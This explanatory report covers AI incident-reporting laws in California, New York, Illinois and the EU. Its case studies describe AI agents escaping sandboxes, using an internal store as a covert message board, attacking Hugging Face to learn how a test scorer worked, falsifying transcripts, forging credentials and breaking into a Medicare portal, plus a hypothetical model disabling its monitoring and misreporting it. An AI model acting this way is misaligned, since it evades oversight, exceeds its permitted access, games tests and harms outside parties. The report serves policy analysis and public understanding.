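# Reporting AI incidents and concerns about AI labs to regulators

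## How regulators learn what happens inside AI labs

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require these companies to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong with their most capable models, known as frontier models. A company report is a developer's notice to an authority about an incident, whether required or voluntary. Employees, contractors and outsiders can also go to an authority themselves with a report about a lab, which is called an individual report.

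### What only the lab can see

A lab trains and tests its models on computers it owns or rents, and it keeps nearly all the evidence of what happens there. That evidence includes logs (time-stamped records of what a model and its users did) and the results of evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). The lab also holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that are needed to run the model. Nobody else can examine a model until the lab releases it or gives an outside tester access, though staff may already be using it every day to write code or run experiments.

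If a model switches off its own monitoring during an internal experiment, the traces are files on the company's servers, and outsiders have no reason to ask for them. An air crash, by contrast, leaves wreckage that investigators can examine.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from a working group that advised California's governor, described the AI industry as opaque in several important areas. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public. The average score was 15% for information about how people use the models and with what effects. It was also unclear whether leading developers had some security measures at all, such as ways to detect insiders who might steal model weights. TIME's coverage of the report noted that visibility matters not only for public products but also for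 testing and use inside the companies, because worrying behaviour might first appear there.

California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) relies heavily on reports to learn about incidents at AI labs. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires Cal OES to set up a mechanism for reporting incidents and to review what companies send, but doesn't give it the power to inspect a lab's servers (text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

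A regulator that relied only on labs would miss things even if every lab were candid, because labs' own knowledge is limited. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology that spreads this fast, and that outside evaluators are more numerous, more varied in background, and independent. A hospital or software firm that builds a product on a model may also encounter a failure long before the lab hears of it.

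### One incident, two reports

In a hypothetical case, a lab lets an unreleased model run experiments on an internal computing cluster over a weekend. On Saturday night the model switches off the program that records its actions, then writes in its progress notes that recording ran without interruption. On Monday an engineer notices a five-hour gap in the log.

The company can reconstruct most of what happened over the weekend. It can check network records to see whether any data left the cluster, use backups to find which files the model changed, and run the model again under the same conditions to see whether it repeats the behaviour. A company report can give an authority all of these findings, along with what the company has changed since. The engineer could not provide this because she has access to her own project and perhaps little else, and she may never hear what the security team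 found.

She does know how her employer handled the matter. Suppose she had reported a shorter gap three weeks earlier, and her manager had closed the ticket without looking into it. After the second gap, the managers decided to describe the weekend as a planned test of the monitoring system. SB 53 excludes deception that a developer provokes in an evaluation designed for that purpose, so the company could conclude on that basis that it had nothing to report. Cal OES would then hear about the weekend only from her. Even if the company did file a report, its lawyers would have little reason to mention the ticket.

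Someone outside the lab would see even less, perhaps only odd traffic from the lab's network reaching a server he runs. But he could report the date and time, and an authority could compare them with the company's account.

Reports from employees and companies can both be unreliable. An employee may misread an event she saw only part of, or hold a grudge. A company has a reputation and a release schedule to protect, and it makes the first judgement on whether the law covers an event at all. But company reports have the large practical advantage of not depending on anyone's courage, whereas an individual report requires a person who knows something, recognises its importance and accepts the risk of sending it.

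The engineer might start with the lab's internal channel, the company's own procedure for staff to raise concerns. If she goes to the state Attorney General instead, her report may be a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids her employer to punish her for making it.

Nobody was harmed in the invented case. If the weekend's events could have led to the kind of harm a law covers, they were a near miss, and legal definitions matter most for near misses.

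### Audits, published documents and the press

Labs already publish a good deal about safety. Many release a system card with each model, describing its tests and known limits. SB 53 has made part of this compulsory. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and every developer the law covers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Companies may redact trade secrets or security details from these public documents, and because they prepare them before a release, the documents don't cover incidents that happen afterward.

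An incident report describes something that has happened and goes only to the authority. All three state laws exempt these reports from public-records requests, so a company can include details it would never publish, but the public cannot check the report. SB 53 also requires a second confidential document, which is easy to confuse with an incident report but covers what the company thinks could happen. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the largest developers send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

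Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to whatever materials the audit reasonably needs. An auditor may find things that nobody at the company thought to report. But the audit is annual and covers only whether the company complied with its framework and transparency duties. An auditor could easily learn of something months after an emergency agency needed to know about it.

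Staff can also go to journalists, and a newspaper reaches the public faster than any agency will. But an editor has no duty to investigate, while Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer files. Going to the press is also legally riskier for the employee, because SB 53 protects employees' disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

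### Which companies the laws bind

The main laws on company reports cover developers based on how much computation they used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

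New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy these thresholds and most of California's definitions almost word for word. The EU AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Neither route depends on the company's revenue.

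The table gives the position as of early October 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | Applies from | Who receives company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); extra duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
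| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission; no revenue threshold | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, and national authorities where appropriate |

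New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but the version that applies is the amendment Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law, with some marked departures. In Illinois, many of the substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill's section on incidents sets no later date, so that duty should begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027.

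Every frontier developer must report incidents, however small its revenue, but in all three states the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a very large model therefore faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't report. This may matter little at present, because few start-ups can afford such a training run. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the three labs named at the start.

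Brookings also mentioned critics' worry that companies will stay just under a threshold to avoid the law. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that a threshold draws a hard line although risk rises gradually, and that computation is at best a stand-in for danger. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

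The state laws use the same key terms. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the law, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Companies must report critical safety incidents, whose EU counterpart is the serious incident. Each state also sets a reporting deadline, which runs from a defined starting point, usually discovery.

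The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Federal agencies do collect reports on aircraft incidents, vehicle defects, reactions to vaccines and cyberattacks, but a model that deceives its developer inside a lab fits none of those categories. If an equivalent federal rule is adopted, each of the three states can accept compliance with it in place of its own rule. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it (preemption).

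### Where the duty came from

The American laws go back to SB 1047, a failed bill that the California senator Scott Wiener proposed in the 2024 session. It would have required developers of very expensive models to test them rigorously for safety and to be able to shut them down. It also contained an early version of the reporting duty, with reports going to the Attorney General. Both houses passed it, but critics feared that it would stifle innovation and crush open-source development, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to TIME, he called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public".

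Newsom then asked three scholars to lead the working group behind the California Report. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse any bill, but it devoted a chapter to adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for systems that collect reports of harmful or unexpected events so that a regulator can spot patterns.

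Bommasani and colleagues argued for such a system on practical grounds. Regulators cannot list in advance every way AI might cause harm, and reports would alert them to harms nobody had predicted. The system would also be fairly cheap, since a company bears the cost of a report only when something has happened. They also acknowledged difficulties. Somebody has to define a reportable event. Agencies need staff to read the reports, and estimates for the federal cyber-incident programme run to billions of dollars over ten years. Compliance can be poor even where the law requires reports, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests. They advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, revising it as reports arrive, and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

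SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, includes much of this. Developers must report incidents, members of the public may report them, and the initial definition of an incident is narrow. The law also covers incidents during a lab's internal use of its models, whereas the chapter dealt mainly with harm after a model's release.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the amendments that substantially scaled back the bill in response to its opponents. They removed the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several categories of critical safety incident now covered only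 events that actually cause harm, so the duty to report no longer applied to most near misses.

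## Which events must be reported

SB 53 requires developers to report any event that fits one of four categories of critical safety incident. Three apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its own developer, is the only one that can cover a near miss. The EU has a different definition, which lawmakers wrote for other kinds of AI product before they added rules for general-purpose models. Both definitions proved hard to apply in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

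### The four categories in the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a lab to report when someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the lab, but only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model, the lab would not have to tell Cal OES unless the theft led to death or injury. That harm might happen months later in another country, and the lab might never find out.

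The catastrophe category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk sets the scale, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed materially, and it must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
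- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) interprets the catastrophe category as limited to harm on that scale. Under this interpretation, if a model gave a user expert help with a chemical weapon that killed 40 people, the developer would probably have no duty to report the incident. The deaths would be too few for that category, and nobody would have lost control of the model, because it did what its user asked.

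Loss of control, which the Act does not define, has its own category, but this too applies only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A single minor injury is enough, but property damage doesn't count. A model that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone would fall outside both this category and the catastrophe category.

The deception category requires no harm, but it has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

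- a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer;
- it used them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior";
- the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The model in the hypothetical weekend case deceived its developer and subverted monitoring. Whether a five-hour gap in a log demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass death is a matter of judgement.

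Summaries of SB 53 often omit this category. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* described it similarly. Other summaries make the law sound broader than it is. A press release about the bill on Senator Wiener's California Senate site gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without the harm conditions in the enacted text.

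New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. An event that doesn't have to be reported in California therefore probably doesn't have to be reported in the other two states either.

### The EU definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act tells providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) reproduced. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

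- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than the one for California's catastrophe category. A single death qualifies, even if the model caused it only indirectly and no one lost control of the model. A breach of fundamental rights can qualify without physical injury. But like most of the American categories, all four outcomes describe harm that has already happened.

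The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 regulates AI models. The Act treats a model as a component and a system as a product built around it, such as software for screening job applicants. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the mismatch arose because the original proposal dealt only with systems, and lawmakers left the definition of a serious incident unchanged when they added the rules on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The Commission has drafted guidance on the definition, but Freshfields noted that the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

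For general-purpose models, two other documents partly fill the gap. The Commission's guidelines extend "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights out of a secure environment. The EU Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has similar wording in Measure 9.3. Under these documents, a lab whose weights were stolen would have to report the theft even if nobody had been hurt. Neither document binds a court, LawAI noted, but only the Commission enforces the rules on models, and it says it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

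The table shows which events require actual harm, as of early October 2026.

| Law | Event | Harm required | Covers near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Unauthorized access to weights, or changing or copying them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | Catastrophic risk that materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
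| California, New York, Illinois | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| EU, Article 3(49) | Harm to people | Death or serious harm to health | No |
| EU, Article 3(49) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | No |
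| EU, Article 3(49) | Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | The infringement itself | No |
| EU, Article 3(49) | Damage to property or the environment | Serious harm | No |
| EU guidelines and Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The breach itself | Unclear |

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, each working on its task for long periods without a human, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging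 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

The trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a file it lacked. Other agents found the note, left their own and began using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took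 the store offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

By the next day agents had set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws in the company's software and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents declined to take part, describing the attack as unethical in their written reasoning.

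METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents had already obtained answers by a shortcut, but their reasoning showed they expected the scorer to reject such answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for shortcuts, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, were responsible for less of it.

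### Whether California's law covered it

No public account of the break-in mentions a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. That rules out the three categories that require harm, including loss of control, although hundreds of agents had left their sandboxes and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had not triggered the law either.

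SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category, and it covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. That is narrower than KQED's explanation that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym tests hacking ability, not whether a model will subvert its developer's monitoring, and Arnold and Llerena thought that the break-in arguably fell outside the exclusion. The messages and internet access in May fall even further outside it, since they began in training runs, where agents were working on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet.

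It is harder to judge whether the condition on deception was met. In July, Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the models may simply have used every available means to solve their tasks, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did. METR's report supplied much of the missing evidence a month later, after Snow had given Cal OES's view. Agents had worked out how to falsify their transcripts, the records of what each agent did, to show one command when they had run another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the falsification it saw was small in scale and looked like testing, but METR could not rule out that its search had missed more elaborate cases.

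In every case METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is probably the best argument that the deception category doesn't apply. The law covers deception "against the frontier developer" that is aimed at its controls or monitoring, and a test scorer is arguably neither. The opposite reading is also reasonable, because OpenAI operated the scorer and kept the transcripts, and a false transcript misleads an engineer who reads it just as well as it misleads a program. OpenAI also says agents used forged administrator credentials against its internal infrastructure. Forging a credential to get past an access control looks much like a deceptive technique that subverts the developer's controls, whatever the agent's purpose. METR did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July.

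Arnold and Llerena thought the condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. They argued that most improvements in a model's abilities make serious harm somewhat more likely, and that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties. Those who disagree can cite OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The break-in also involved two kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But the definition also requires a material risk of harm on a catastrophic scale, and the Act gives no baseline against which a developer could measure an increase.

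It is also unclear whether the internal research model was a frontier model, because LawAI found no public data showing whether its training crossed SB 53's computing threshold. OpenAI said only that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The facts published in August make it less clear whether the deception category applied than Cal OES's statement suggests. The agency's conclusion is still defensible, mainly because of the condition on catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could have reached the same conclusion in good faith.

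Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, did not argue that SB 53 covered the break-in. In July he told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but thought it would need more work as AI changed. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because it gave several ways for an event to qualify. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the yearly review that the Act requires concerns only which models and developers it covers, according to the text in AGORA's archive. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident therefore needs a separate initiative, such as the order Newsom signed in September asking state agencies to recommend a wider definition.

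### Whether EU law covered it

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It is less clear that it had to.

LawAI argued that, going only by the wording of Article 3(49), serious harm to property is the only category that could plausibly apply. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. But "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least where the Act deals with AI systems, and the agents did not damage any.

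The Commission's wider reading changes the result. Its guidelines cover breaches "related to the model" and give self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights out, as an example, so the model can evidently be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to. Neither document explains when a breach becomes serious. LawAI thought that the number of agents, their escape from isolation and the falsified transcripts all suggested the breach was serious.

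The reporting duty probably applies to this incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The Act generally covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly released two days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. An indirect role is enough, so its part in the attack could bring the whole incident within the duty. The main attacker was an internal research model that was never for sale, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover it, and the duty might not have applied if that model had acted alone. If the duty does cover the whole incident, LawAI thinks the report would have to describe the research model too, since an account that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the relevant information.

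OpenAI's other incidents show how much the uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI wrote that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It did report that agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed.

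### How high the bar should be

California's legislators wrote that timely reports would keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Critics argue that reports under the present definition cannot do this, because a state would learn of a catastrophe that killed 50 people without a company report. Arnold and Llerena write that a law that requires reports only after massive harm gives the government little information it wouldn't already have.

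They made a similar point about deception, which a developer must report only after establishing that its model deceived it and that the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Showing both often requires the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They argued that legislators could require reports on many more events without adding much burden, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short description. They suggested that reports should cover whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, and that loss of control or deception should be enough on its own to require a report.

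OpenAI's own timeline somewhat supports this argument. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. Each was a near miss that OpenAI did not have to report to any outside authority. Secrecy also makes it hard to know how common such events are. KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures at the time, and that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had none.

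A lower reporting threshold might not have prevented the attack, though. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If the law had covered failures of containment, OpenAI's report on the compromise it found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, while the attack was under way. Only a report on what staff saw in late May could have reached Cal OES in time, but the people who ran OpenAI's incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant.

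One argument for a high bar is that Cal OES has to read the reports. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Models often break rules in tests. An earlier METR study, which Arnold and Llerena quoted, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake one instead. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym runs alone. If every attempt to get round a restriction were reportable, an emergency office with few AI specialists could receive so many reports of trivial cheating that it would overlook the next serious break-in.

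Harm is also fairly easy to recognise. People can usually agree that someone has died, but they disagree about whether a developer has lost control of a model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the Hugging Face break-in a loss of control. According to Common Dreams, she said people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function (a badly designed measure of success) in a system pursuing a task it had been given. Others called the same event a warning shot. If a legal duty depends on such words, cautious companies will report almost everything and aggressive ones almost nothing. Companies have made a similar complaint about the EU definition, and DLA Piper found many of its terms undefined or vague.

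A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Labs learn much of what they know about dangerous behaviour from tests they choose to run, and a lab that must report every bad result has a reason to run fewer. Arnold and Llerena accepted that badly designed duties create this incentive. To counter it, they proposed setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports.

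The objection about vague words also applies to the present law, so it is weaker than it first appears. The deception category is the only one of the four that can cover a near miss, and it is the vaguest. Legislators could both lower the reporting threshold and make the duty clearer by listing events that an engineer can observe, such as someone copying unreleased weights or a model attacking an outside computer without instructions. LawAI favours this approach. Such a list would have covered the Hugging Face incident without anyone having to decide what the agents intended or whether OpenAI had lost control of them.

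Such a list would limit the flood of reports only if its items were narrow. The breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer would have added a manageable number of reports, at least if the companies found and disclosed most of the breakouts that occurred. But "circumvention of a developer's controls", which LawAI would also include, could cover anything from the takeover of a research cluster to an agent opening a file it was told to ignore. The line between serious and trivial events is hardest to draw for near misses inside a lab, because there is no outside victim to show that the event was serious.

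## How a company detects and reports an incident

A company can report an incident only after someone there has noticed it and worked out what it was, and most legal deadlines start only then. On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. Eighty-four days later, OpenAI told the agency that runs the site. The company didn't know about the break-in for up to 55 of those days, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have started until after that.

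### From the first sign to the final report

Labs detect misbehaving models in several ways. A monitoring tool may raise an alert while the model is running, as one did at OpenAI two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer may spot something odd in a log. A company can also search old records for behaviour it missed at the time, which is how OpenAI found the Australian break-in. Sometimes outsiders notice first. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including its agents' intrusion into RubyGems, only after others had made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

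The company then has to classify the event, and the process may end there. According to The Business Times, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring of 2026 and chose not to disclose it. Other coverage said the company had missed the takeover. OpenAI later said that it had not considered this a security incident and that the behaviour resembled things it had already reported. Nobody outside the company could question that judgement until researchers found the wiki.

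If the company decides that the law covers the event, it sends a first notice. Under SB 53, this notice can be very short. Cal OES must collect four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The company may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

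If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, because OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI published its detailed technical account on 26 August, and the Act would not have required it to send those findings to Cal OES.

The EU Code of Practice asks for much more. The first report should give:

- when the incident started and ended;
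- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role;
- what the company has done, and what it recommends the authorities do.

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, with a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and any failed safeguards. It should also mention related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

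Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, lets a company send an incomplete first report and investigate afterward. The company must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. SB 53 has no similar rule on preserving evidence.

### How long the company has

The table gives the deadlines for a first report, as of early October 2026.

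| Rule | Event | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the risk |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
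| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
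| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | As above |

Under SB 53, a company sends the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES. For an ordinary case, the RAISE Act sets the shortest deadline of the American and EU rules, allowing a fifth of the time California does. The EU Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a cyberattack than a death, probably because attacks and infrastructure failures can keep spreading while a company writes its report.

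Companies don't have to follow Article 73 yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. Governor Hochul's office said New York's 72 hours run from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. If so, a company could investigate for weeks before the 72 hours start. The version of the Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter, because it also started the 72 hours once a company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. The EU Code similarly covers cases in which a company has good reason to suspect, but hasn't confirmed, that its model was involved.

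### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in on 23 November 2026, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

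The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public interface, without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

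OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past activity spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company was looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. It waited another four weeks to notify the agency, and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

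The notice was an email sent at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The flaw had been open to anyone who found it for nearly three months after OpenAI's agent used it.

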